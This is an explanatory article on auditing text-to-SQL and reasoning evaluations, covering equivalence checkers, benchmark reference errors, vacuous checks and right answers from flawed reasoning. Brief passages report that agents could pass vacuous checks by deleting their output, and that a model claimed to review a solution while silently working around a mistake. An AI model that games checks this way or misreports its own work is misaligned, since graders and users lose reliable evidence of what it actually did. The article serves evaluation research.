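The models had the query but not the data, so a reasonable query for the wrong thing could pass. In an example from the same paper, a user asks who wrote "graphclust". The model's query for a publication with that name returns nothing, yet passes the plausibility check. But the plain-English explanation shows that the query looks for a *publication's* authors, and the system reports that no publication called graphclust exists. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, and the next query finds its author, Tabea Rebafka.

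## How are answers audited against reference queries?

In an audit, people take a sample of questions that a system has already answered and check separately whether each answer and each query was right. This takes longer than computing execution accuracy, but it can show whether a correct answer of zero came from a correct query or from a wrong one that happened to return zero.

### The steps of an audit

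For the clinic's question about Leeds patients, an audit could go like this:

1. An auditor who knows the data writes a reference query from the question alone. Someone who had already seen `result = 'positive'` in the generated query could easily accept it and repeat the mistake.
2. The auditor runs both queries and compares the results. Both return 0.
3. The auditor compares the queries themselves, by reading them or with software. They differ only in `POS` and `positive`.
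4. The auditor runs both queries on an altered database where the answer isn't zero. A simple way to make one is to copy the data, pick a patient from another city who tested positive for malaria in 2025, and change that patient's city to Leeds. This keeps the staff's own spelling of the test result. The reference query now returns 1 and the generated query still returns 0.
5. If the queries differ in a way that matters, a second person decides which one fits the question, without knowing which one the model wrote.

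The third and fourth steps make up for each other's weaknesses. Two correct queries can be worded very differently, so a difference in wording may not matter unless it changes a result. But a test on one altered database can miss a mistake that a reader would notice at once, such as a condition on cost that nobody asked for.

### Recording the answer and the query separately

Each audited question goes into one of four cells.

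| | Right query | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The query for Leeds filters on `POS`, and the model reports 0 | The query for Leeds filters on `positive`, and the model reports 0 |
| **Wrong answer** | The query for all cities filters on `POS`, but the connection drops and the model reports 0 | The query for all cities filters on `positive`, and the model reports 0 instead of 40 |

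Execution accuracy can't distinguish between the two cells in the top row. Experts reviewed 100 matching BIRD queries for Kim and colleagues and found that 21 belonged in the top right cell.

Auditors should fill in one table for zero-valued answers and another for the rest. In the earlier invented test, wrong queries produced 1.3% of all the right answers, but 15% of the right answers that were zero. A random sample of 200 answers from that test would contain about 21 zeros, and only one or two of those would be right answers from wrong queries. It is better to sample zeros separately, and to weight the two samples by their shares of all answers when estimating an overall rate.

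### How many answers should an auditor check?

Suppose a share $p$ of the zeros that match the reference came from wrong queries. The chance that a random sample of $n$ such zeros contains no wrong query is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If an auditor checks 60 zeros and finds nothing wrong, as many as 5% of all the zeros could still come from wrong queries. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 checked zeros with no errors. An and Rigger did this calculation for labels that language models had assigned to pairs of queries. They checked 50 labels by hand, agreed with all of them, and concluded that the error rate was below 5.8%.

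The bound applies only to the group that the auditor sampled. If only three of the 60 answers were zeros, the bound for zeros alone would be 63%. The 5% bound also holds only if the auditor notices every wrong query. If the auditor catches only half of them, 60 clean cases give a bound of about 10%. Even with full detection, finding one wrong query among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%.

*Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application* (Far, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of liver disease research, scored the SQL and the output separately, but its audit was too small to settle much. Clinicians wrote 30 questions about a table of 2,420 liver cancer patients, and a data scientist wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o wrote 19 correct queries and gave 19 correct outputs when it had a description of every column. It got 16 of each when a search step picked out the columns that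 seemed relevant.

Equal totals don't prove that the correct queries and correct answers belonged to the same questions, because right answers from wrong queries could cancel out wrong answers from right ones. But the study also lists 19 and 16 questions as fully correct. If that means both the query and the output were correct, no right answer came from a wrong query in either setup. With only 19 right answers, though, the upper bound on the share from wrong queries is still 15%. The query and output scores also weren't fully independent, since small numerical differences in the output were accepted only when the SQL was accurate.

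Neither Far and colleagues nor the much larger benchmark audits described below report zeros separately, so none of them gives a measured figure to compare with the 15% for zeros in the invented test.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Software can take over part of the comparison between queries. He, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *VeriEQL*, describe the checker that Zhu and Choi later used on training rewards, and *SpotIt* applies an extended version of it to benchmark queries. The search for a separating database works as follows:

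1. Choose a limit $K$ and give every table up to $K$ rows of unknown values.
2. Write down the rules of the schema as conditions on those values, for example that no two patients share a number.
3. Express the result of each query as a formula in the unknown values.
4. Add the condition that the two results differ.
5. Pass everything to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions.

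In an example from *SpotIt*, one query selects rows with an `id` above 1 and the other selects rows with an `id` above 2. For a single row with `id` $x$, the results differ when exactly one of $x > 1$ and $x > 2$ is true. The solver finds $x = 2$. For the clinic's two filters, one row with a test value of `POS` is enough to make the results differ, provided that the other values in the row fit the question.

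If the solver finds such a database, the queries aren't equivalent. *SpotIt* then runs both queries on it in SQLite, because the formulas don't always match the behaviour of real database software. Between 93% and 96% of its counterexamples passed this test. A counterexample doesn't show which of the two queries is wrong, or that an organisation could hold such data. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) mentions a later tool, SpotIt+, that lets users add constraints on the data.

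The solver can prove that two queries are equivalent on every database with at most $K$ rows per table. *SpotIt* starts with one row and goes up to five. Raising the limit from one to two exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little. Higher limits also take longer to check. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL took 13.6 times as long on BIRD with three rows as with two.

In *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of search with a checker that can prove equivalence on databases of any size but can't produce a counterexample. They run the checker first. If it finds no proof, they run VeriEQL with up to ten rows per table, and if that fails too, they use ready-made test databases.

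### What a search can miss

A search can also end without a counterexample because it ran out of time or because the software doesn't support part of the SQL. In these cases, *SpotIt* leaves the generated query marked correct. It could handle about 95% of the query pairs on BIRD, but only 51 to 61% on Spider 2.0. *VeriPIE* (2026), which uses such searches to choose between candidate queries, goes back to comparing results when a search is inconclusive. An auditor should record an inconclusive search as "unknown" rather than "equivalent".

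Errors also occur with supported queries. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL accepted the conditions `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent without any warning. They collected 1,111 pairs of queries from Spider and BIRD that at least one of three tools, including VeriEQL and their own SQLWitness, had told apart.

| Difference between the queries | Pairs | SQLWitness told them apart | VeriEQL told them apart |
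|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of text | 51 | 88% | 14% |
| Handling of NULL | 180 | 97% | 49% |
| Filter conditions | 204 | 91% | 53% |
| Joins | 266 | 96% | 59% |

These differences matter for zeros because misspelled values, NULLs and failed joins often cause false zeros. A clean result from VeriEQL is therefore weak evidence about text filters like the clinic's. *SpotIt* supports text and dates better, but it distinguished slightly fewer query pairs than VeriEQL in An and Rigger's tests.

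SQLWitness fills small tables with a few standard values and the constants from both queries, then runs the queries on the real database software instead of using a solver. For the clinic, those constants would include both `POS` and `positive`. Checking a pair takes 0.12 seconds on average, so an auditor could run SQLWitness first and use the slower checkers only for pairs it can't separate. SQLWitness never generated a negative number, so it couldn't distinguish a query that sorts places by longitude from one that sorts them by the absolute value of longitude.

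*SpotIt* ignores databases on which one query returns nothing and the other returns NULL, to focus on counterexamples that matter in practice. The difference is unimportant for most users. But a program may turn the NULL into a 0 before the model sees it, so an audit of zero-valued answers should keep such cases.

### What the search found on BIRD

*SpotIt* examined the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD's development questions. It searched for counterexamples only to queries that had passed the execution accuracy check. It also tried each counterexample on the other systems' queries for the same question, which caught a few more differences. The systems' accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, a loss of 15 to 21% of the queries that had passed. The table shows the five systems with the highest execution accuracy.

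| System | Execution accuracy | Score after the search | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1st to 4th |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2nd to 1st |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3rd to 6th |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4th to 2nd |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.2% | 58.0% | 5th to 3rd |

It would be wrong to conclude that a fifth of the accepted queries were mistakes. The researchers inspected 50 of the queries that CSC-SQL (32B) lost. In 26% of these cases the generated query was wrong, and in 10% the question was ambiguous. In the remaining 64% or so, the fault lay with the reference query. If the sample is typical, real mistakes account for about 54 of the 207 queries that this system lost, or 3.5 points of its score instead of 13.5. (With a sample of 50, anything from 2 to 5 points is plausible.)

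One of the faulty reference queries is meant to find the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Its condition, `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, should exclude both `-` and `+-`, but SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only `-`. The generated query excludes both. The two queries return the same date of birth on BIRD's database, so they match by coincidence, and the reference is the wrong one.

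When all ten systems disagreed with the reference query, the reference was usually faulty. For 36 questions, every system's query returned the same result as the reference on BIRD's data but a different result on another database. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

An auditor can also ask a language model whether two queries are equivalent. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-4 models on this, asking about each pair three times and accepting a unanimous verdict. If the verdicts differed, they could ask up to five times and take the majority. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) also reports that verdicts vary between runs, and uses a confidence score from the judge model to give uncertain verdicts less weight.

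Zeng and colleagues then added a step that rewrote nested queries as joins, and they had the model simulate running both queries on a small database and then on a modified copy. They compared the old and new procedures on 160 artificial pairs.

| Procedure | Equivalent pairs recognised (of 80) | Non-equivalent pairs recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 72 |
| Revised | 76 | 67 |

The revised judge wrongly rejects far fewer correct queries, but it accepts 13 wrong ones instead of 8. Zeng and colleagues consider weaker detection of non-equivalent pairs tolerable because their system writes few wrong queries. An audit of matching zeros should put detection first, because it is meant to find wrong queries among answers that look right. These models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current judge would perform.

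An and Rigger used a much newer model, Claude Fable 5, for a narrower task. One agent examined a pair of queries and a database on which they returned different results, then labelled the difference between the queries. Three other agents checked the label, and at least two had to agree. These checks confirmed 94.4% of the labels, and the researchers resolved the rest by hand. This task is easier than judging equivalence because the input already shows that the queries differ and where.

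The two methods complement each other. A search for a separating database produces a counterexample that anyone can rerun, whereas a judge's verdict has to be taken on trust. But a judge that has the question can detect that the reference query doesn't answer it, which the search can't do. Kim and colleagues' judge was less accurate when it could see that two results matched, so an auditor should hide matching zeros from the judge.

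### Errors in the reference queries

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports an audit of the reference queries. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query, ran test queries on the database and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently assessed every question the agent had flagged, and all four discussed the ones on which those two disagreed. They also looked for more cases of any recurring mistake.

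Auditors found errors in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD's Mini-Dev set (52.8%) and in 76 of 121 from a version of Spider 2.0 (62.8%). More than half of the faulty questions in each set involved a misunderstanding of the data or the schema. For instance, four Spider 2.0 reference queries leave out nearly all of the last day in a date range because they convert the end date to midnight at the start of that day. Other mistakes come from missing background knowledge. For example, one BIRD question asks about grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten.

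Some of these errors are in the question rather than the query. In 78 of the 263 BIRD cases, the question was ambiguous or didn't specify the form of the answer, sometimes in addition to another fault. An earlier review of the same 498 questions found errors in only 32%, so the error rate depends on how closely reviewers check and what they count as an error.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They rewrote 41 reference queries and reworded 19 questions. For six questions they also altered the data, because wrong queries gave the same result as the corrected reference. One of the six was which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The original reference sorts the lap times as text, which puts an eleven-minute lap before a two-minute one. This mistake didn't change the result on the existing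 data, so they added a lap of 11:00.365.

They then ran 16 systems on both versions of the 100 questions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL, the previous leader, dropped to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second to eleventh. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32. With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two systems means little, so the new ranking isn't reliable either. But the ranking on the uncorrected sample was close to the ranking on the full development set (a correlation of 0.85), so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the change.

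Yang and colleagues found a similar error rate with a different method. Their tool, SQLDriller, has a model write ten candidate queries for a question, then uses the equivalence checkers to find small databases on which the candidates return different results. A language model reads each small database and answers the question directly, without SQL. If the reference query's results differ from these answers, the reference is suspect, and the tool proposes the candidate whose results match the answers most often.

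The direct answers were right 91% of the time on Spider and 83% on BIRD. Without special instructions, the model gave 0 for the sum or maximum of no rows, where SQL returns NULL. It also ignored rows with absurd values, such as a dog aged 2,147,483,648, so the researchers used only databases with realistic values.

Four students reviewed every question after SQLDriller had suggested its corrections. They found errors in 37.7% of Spider's 2,147 test questions and 50.1% of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The review took 80 working hours per dataset, or two to three minutes per question, so they may well have missed some errors.

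A common mistake in Spider's reference queries is leaving out zero counts. One training question asks for the name of each aircraft and how many flights it completed. The reference uses an inner join, so it leaves out every aircraft with no flights instead of listing it with a 0. More than 150 training questions have the same fault. Three leading systems that relied on this training data made the mistake on all ten similar questions the researchers tried. On test questions with the same faulty pattern, execution accuracy rewarded the mistake and penalised any query that kept the zeros.

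Correcting the references lowered the scores of all six systems that Yang and colleagues retested, by 5.6 to 23.9 points. In Jin and Zhu's study, corrections raised the scores of 12 of 16 systems. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues tested older systems that had learned from the faulty data, through training or from examples in the prompt. CodeS, a system trained on such data, lost points in both studies. Jin and Zhu also clarified ambiguous questions, which helps any system that follows a question's wording closely.

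A mistake is especially hard to find when the generated query and the reference query share it, because neither an equivalence checker nor an altered database will show a difference between them. CodeS left out the same `DISTINCT` as the human annotators on two of the 100 questions, so its queries matched the references until the references were corrected.

### When two independent versions agree

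One safeguard is to have two people or two different models write the reference independently, and to trust it if they agree. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such agreement is, using Chinese logic puzzles instead of databases. Two AI agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately translated each puzzle into a formal model, and a solver computed the answers from each translation. A human expert, helped by another agent, then reviewed the translations, including those that had given the same answer.

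| Outcome of the review | Answers agreed at first | Answers differed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations correct | 58.7% | 9.5% (same answer, written differently) |
| One needed correction | none reported | 81.1% |
| Both needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| The puzzle was ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

In more than a quarter of the cases where the answers agreed, both translations needed correction. The table doesn't show how often the correction changed the answer, so some of these may have been right answers from wrong translations. The rate for SQL could be different, because the puzzles are long and complicated and both agents worked from the same instructions. Still, this result is a good reason for an auditor to review some of the questions where all the answers agree.

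*HyperLogic* also describes two ways to check a translation against the original text, and both can be used on a reference query. To look for a missing condition, the reviewer looks at situations the translation allows and asks whether the text rules any of them out. To look for a condition that doesn't belong, the reviewer removes one condition at a time and asks whether the text permits any of the situations that the translation now allows.

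When the reference query returns 0, the first check has no rows to examine. This matters little, because adding a missing condition to an empty result leaves it empty. The second check is more important. If the auditor removes `result = 'POS'` from the clinic's reference query, it returns the 25 malaria tests of Leeds patients in 2025. If one of them has the result `P`, which the second branch uses for positive, the reference query is wrong, and so is the zero that both queries returned.

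## Does a right answer show that the reasoning was right?

An auditor can read a query, run it again and try it on other data. But when a language model solves a physics problem or searches the web, a grader may have only the final answer and the model's own account of how it got there. A right answer is weaker evidence for that account the more often faulty reasoning would have led to the same answer.

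### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a grader has some idea of how often a procedure is right, and then learns that its answer matches the expected one. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the procedure is right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

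The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If wrong procedures matched as often as right ones, it would be 1 and the match would leave the odds unchanged. A right query always matches a correct reference query, so for queries the ratio is 1 divided by the chance that a wrong query matches.

| What the wrong queries had to match | Chance of a match | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A zero, in the earlier invented test | 70% | 1.4 |
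| Any other answer, in the same test | 2% | 50 |
| One small database of Rai and colleagues | 29.5% | 3.4 |
| That database and random altered copies | 16.8% | 6.0 |
| That database and copies chosen to expose known mistakes | 1.5% | 67 |

In the invented test, a result that matches the correct answer multiplies the odds that the query is right by 50, unless that answer is zero, in which case it multiplies them by less than 1.5.

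A match on another database adds evidence that a query is right only if that database could expose a wrong query that matched on the earlier ones. If a wrong query had an independent 30% chance of matching on each of five databases, it would match on all five about once in 400 tries. But five databases without a positive Leeds patient are no better than one at exposing a query that filters on `positive`, because if it matches on the first, it will match on the rest. The random copies in the table less than doubled the ratio, while the copies chosen with the mistakes in mind raised it about twentyfold.

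A mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match. If the reference query is correct, one mismatch is enough to show that the query being tested is wrong.

### Programs that are right by accident

Researchers encountered this problem before language models wrote SQL. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) is about systems that learn, from question-answer pairs alone, to translate questions into small programs. The training data doesn't include the correct programs, so the system has to search for programs that produce the right answer. Many of these are *spurious*, meaning that they give the right answer but don't express the question's meaning.

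One example is a table of five races with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The table has two first places, one in Finland in 2003 and one in Thailand in 2007, so the answer is Thailand. Two wrong programs also return Thailand. One picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which was in Thailand because that race was a relay and took longer. The other subtracts one from the year in the last row, 2008, and looks up the venue for 2007.

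On average, about 25,000 programs gave the right answer to a question. In a smaller sample of questions with a known correct program, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to it. If the two averages are comparable, only about one in eight programs that gave the right answer was itself correct.

Pasupat and Liang removed spurious programs by changing the data:

1. They made 30 altered tables for each question by redrawing the cells within each column. Any entry that the question mentions, such as "1st", had to appear in the new table.
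2. They ran every matching program on all 30 tables and grouped the programs that always gave the same answers. This produced 1,237 groups per question on average.
3. They picked the five tables that would best separate the groups and had crowd workers answer the question on each one.
4. They discarded every program that disagreed with the workers.

In one altered table, the last first-place finish is in China but the first-place finish with the longest time is in Germany, so the program that looks at times gives the wrong answer. Keeping "1st" in the table serves the same purpose as the constants that Zhong and colleagues put in their random databases.

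With error-free answers for the five tables, the method removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. The crowd workers made mistakes and sometimes read the question differently. Their answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of questions and eliminated the correct ones for another 9%. On the remaining questions, they removed 92.1% of the spurious programs, so a correct program was about 13 times as likely to remain as a spurious one. If a question started with 3,000 correct programs and 22,000 spurious ones, about 1,700 spurious ones would be left, and the chance that a matching program was correct would rise from 12% to about 63%.

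The method needs no reference query. People only have to answer the question using a small table, and that answer is easier to write and check than a program.

### Checks that pass because nothing happened

Engineers use model checking to test whether a hardware or software design has a given property in every state it can reach. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never receives a request satisfies this property *vacuously*, even if it could not send an acknowledgment.

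The clinic's data can produce the same effect. Suppose the manager asks whether every Leeds patient with a positive malaria test had a follow-up visit. A query for such patients without a follow-up visit returns nothing, so the model answers yes. But no Leeds patient had tested positive, so the answer would have been yes even if the clinic never followed anyone up.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa research laboratory reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, in the specification or in the assumptions about the system's surroundings.

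To detect a vacuous pass, the engineer makes one part of the property as demanding as possible and runs the check again. If the property still passes, that part had no effect on the result. In the notation of model checking, the example is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{request} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\,\text{acknowledgment}),$$

where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state the system can reach" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, whatever happens next".

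| Replacement | What the new property requires | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| "An acknowledgment follows" becomes false | No request ever occurs | The original passed because there were no requests |
| "A request occurs" becomes true | An acknowledgment always comes eventually | Acknowledgments arrive whether or not there are requests |

For the clinic, the first replacement means treating every positive Leeds patient as an exception. If the query still returns nothing, there were no patients to follow up. This resembles dropping conditions from a query that returned nothing, since both methods change one part and check whether the result changes.

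The simple replacement is reliable when the part occurs only once in the property, but Gurfinkel and Chechik show that it can go wrong when the part occurs twice, as p does in "if p is true now, it will remain true in the next state". Adding an unrelated variable to the model can change the verdict in such cases, so they propose a definition that doesn't depend on such details.

AI agents can exploit vacuous checks, which pass even when the thing they are supposed to check is missing. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, so an agent could have completed a task by deleting its output.

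A vacuous pass can also be harmless. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of conversations between ten people and an AI companion, with 26 automatic checks on the files. Two pass vacuously because the items they look for are no longer in the data. The researchers keep both checks in case the items reappear.

### Search agents that skip conditions

Evidence from beyond database queries comes from tasks where a model must do several things to reach one answer. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions, and gave them to web-search agents. Another language model read each agent's search record and noted whether the results supported, contradicted or left open each condition.

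Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent without added help, got 57% of the questions right. For a third of those right answers (19 of the 57 percentage points), it had not found support for every condition.

| Tongyi DeepResearch | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support for every condition | 38% | 10% |
| At least one condition unsupported or contradicted | 19% | 33% |

The agent was right 79% of the time when it had found full support and 37% of the time when it hadn't. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, so a right answer was only modest evidence of a complete search. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because most of the fully supported "wrong" answers the researchers inspected were acceptable but missing from the answer key.

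Only evidence from the search counted as support, so an agent that already knew a condition was true and didn't look it up was counted as not having verified it. Some of the 19 points may come from sound knowledge rather than luck, but a reader couldn't tell which from the search record.

### Where did the answer come from?

An agent can also find the answer already stated somewhere during a test, for example on a web page that quotes the benchmark. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested the effect of this by planting answers. They gave three models the same questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered with the normal sources, with a source that stated the correct answer, and with a matching source that stated a wrong one.

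| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Success was 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong. The two sources differed only in the answer they stated, so the models' success depended partly on that answer. The difference combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one, and both kinds of source changed the scores.

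Planting the correct answer also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model scored 5 points higher than the smaller one with normal sources, but the two were level when the answer was planted. These are older open models tested on one benchmark, and because the answers were planted, the results don't show how often agents come across answers on their own.

### Right answers with a false step

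Physics problems let researchers count reasoning errors more directly. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which reviewer had proposed each label.

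| 237 solutions | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Of the 107 solutions with a false step, 24 (22%) still ended with the right answer. Every solution without a false step ended with the right answer, so a right answer was about 4.5 times as likely without a false step as with one (the likelihood ratio).

But a false step isn't always serious, because the count includes any false claim, even one made while exploring an idea that the solution later drops. The researchers recorded the first false step and didn't judge how much the final answer depended on it, so the table doesn't show how many of the 24 solutions failed as arguments.

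The researchers excluded multiple-choice and recall-only questions, which made lucky answers unlikely. The count of 24 is also uncertain because the lead author had to decide the labels for 16 of them.

*GRACE* (2026) studied how models reason about a given text. Among the solutions with at least one step that was unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still ended with the right answer. Even if every faithful solution ended with the right answer, a right answer would be at most about twice as likely after faithful reasoning as after unfaithful reasoning (a likelihood ratio of about 2). In one example, the model ignores the text and uses a memorised fact that happens to match the expected answer. In another, the model corrects an earlier mistake, so the final answer comes from a sound step.

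*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 44% to 63% of right answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, came with flawed reasoning. The comparable figure for the physics solutions is 16% (24 of 154). The mathematics study used small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and identified flawed reasoning with an automatic score instead of expert review. Either difference could explain much of the gap. These percentages are shares of right answers, so calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the number of flawed solutions that reached wrong answers.

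### Good replies with bad reasons

Errors can be much more common in a written explanation than in the result. For each of 1,533 messages in the *RealCompanion* dataset, a language model worked out what the person was referring to, decided where that information was (in the recent messages, for example, or in an earlier exchange) and wrote down why. Later steps checked the evidence and produced a reference reply.

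Behnam and colleagues then had a different model audit the dataset. It flagged 395 cases (25.8%) as having a written reason that didn't justify the recorded location. The researchers read 40 of these and agreed with the model on 34, so they estimate that close to a fifth of the written reasons were wrong. When a judge compared the reference replies with the conversations, it disputed only 7 of the 1,533 (0.46%), and the researchers kept five of those unchanged.

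The most common fault in the model's reasons was saying that something didn't appear in the recent messages when it did.

The two error rates aren't directly comparable. Before the final count, the researchers withdrew 67 items and repaired many replies, including 129 from which they removed an unsupported part, but they left the faulty reasons unchanged. A later step also checked the evidence for each reply against the conversation, so a reply didn't rest on the written reason alone. The audit shows that a process with later checks can produce good results from poorly explained decisions, but it doesn't show how good the replies would have been without those checks and repairs.

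### Should graders score the steps as well as the answer?

One group of researchers wants graders to check both the answer and the reasoning. In earlier work, Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) used labels for the individual steps of a solution. Lightman's group also released PRM800K, a large set of these labels for mathematics problems. Yeadon and colleagues cite their work as evidence that models learn better from labels on steps than from labels on answers.

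*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a score based only on answers can't distinguish a model that reliably builds correct steps from one that uses a shortcut, because most problems have many possible routes to the answer. The paper adds that people also use the steps themselves, for instance to teach or to find a bug, and that a wrong step can cause harm later even if the final answer is right.

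The measured likelihood ratios support the first part of this, because with a ratio of 2 to 5, many right answers can still come from faulty steps. In text-to-SQL, the main harm comes when someone reuses the faulty query. If the clinic saves the query that filters on `positive` and runs it every month, the query will keep returning zero after a Leeds patient tests positive.

The simplest reply is that users only need the answer. The manager asked for a number and got the right one, and someone who only needs the result of a physics problem loses nothing from a false step if the result is right. This is convincing when someone can check the answer independently and won't use the procedure again. In ordinary use nobody has the right answer to compare with, so the manager relies on how the system did on earlier questions. Those results are a good guide if the questions were varied enough to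 expose the system's mistakes, but not if most of the answers were zero.

Supporting answers better and getting more of them right can also be separate goals. Ko and colleagues tried to improve an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b in two ways. One forced it to keep searching, and the other showed it a running list of which conditions the evidence supported.

| Agent | Right, with full support | Right, without full support | Wrong |
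|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17% | 22% | 61% |
| Forced to keep searching | 32% | 10% | 57% |
| Shown the list of conditions | 32% | 19% | 49% |

Forcing the agent to keep searching nearly doubled the share of right answers with full support but barely raised the total share of right answers. The list raised that total by about 12 points, and its whole advantage over forced searching came from right answers without full support. A grader who required full support would rate the two agents equally, but a user who only needed right answers would clearly prefer the agent with the list.

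Another objection to grading steps is that graders make mistakes, and people do find it hard to locate an error. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. But answer keys contain errors too. The same researchers found that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

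The objection is stronger against automatic judges. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) audited a mathematics score that counts a solution only if its answer is right and a language model approves its reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers, changed one number in the middle of each, and left the final answer unchanged.

| Judge | Accepted unedited solutions | Accepted solutions with a changed number |
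|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% |
| R1-distill, the judge the score normally uses | 90% | 92% |

For this kind of error, the judge's approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it adds almost no evidence about the reasoning once the answer is known to be right. A lenient reader might forgive a single wrong number as a typing error, since the later steps still use the correct one, but deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference to the judges' verdicts. The first two judges became much stricter only when the final answer was wrong, so they were mostly grading the answer again.

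Yeadon and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight other models that checked the physics solutions. Telling these models the correct answer helped them find errors in solutions with wrong answers. The study found no evidence that it helped with solutions that had a false step but a right answer, which grading by the final answer misses.

Steps that a program can run, such as a formal translation or a query, are easier to grade than written reasoning because they can be tested on new cases. The reviewers in *HyperLogic* found faults even in pairs of translations that had given the same answer. The poor results for judges of written reasoning therefore don't apply to running a query on an altered database.

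A written explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked problems that contained mistakes, such as a wrong result for "$7 less than $40". Some models identified and corrected the mistake. Another wrote that it would review the solution for errors, then worked around the mistake without identifying it. A grader can judge whether the written argument in such a solution is valid but can't be sure that the model relied on it.

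This objection matters more when the grader wants to predict what the model will do next than when people will use the argument itself. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on how the model found it. For SQL, the objection applies to the model's explanation of the query but not to the query itself, since the database runs exactly what the model wrote.

Changing the input can test how a model reached its answer without relying on the steps it wrote down. Luo and Peng compared this method with an automatic score that searched each agent's record for a single source containing both the words of the question and the answer. The score recognised successes that came from one planted source well, but it did worse than guessing when they split the planted answer between two sources. Replacing the correct planted answer with a wrong one still lowered success by 11.8 and 14.6 points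 in the two models they tested.

But someone has to know the right answer for the changed input, and the answers that Pasupat and Liang collected from crowd workers sometimes ruled out the correct program.
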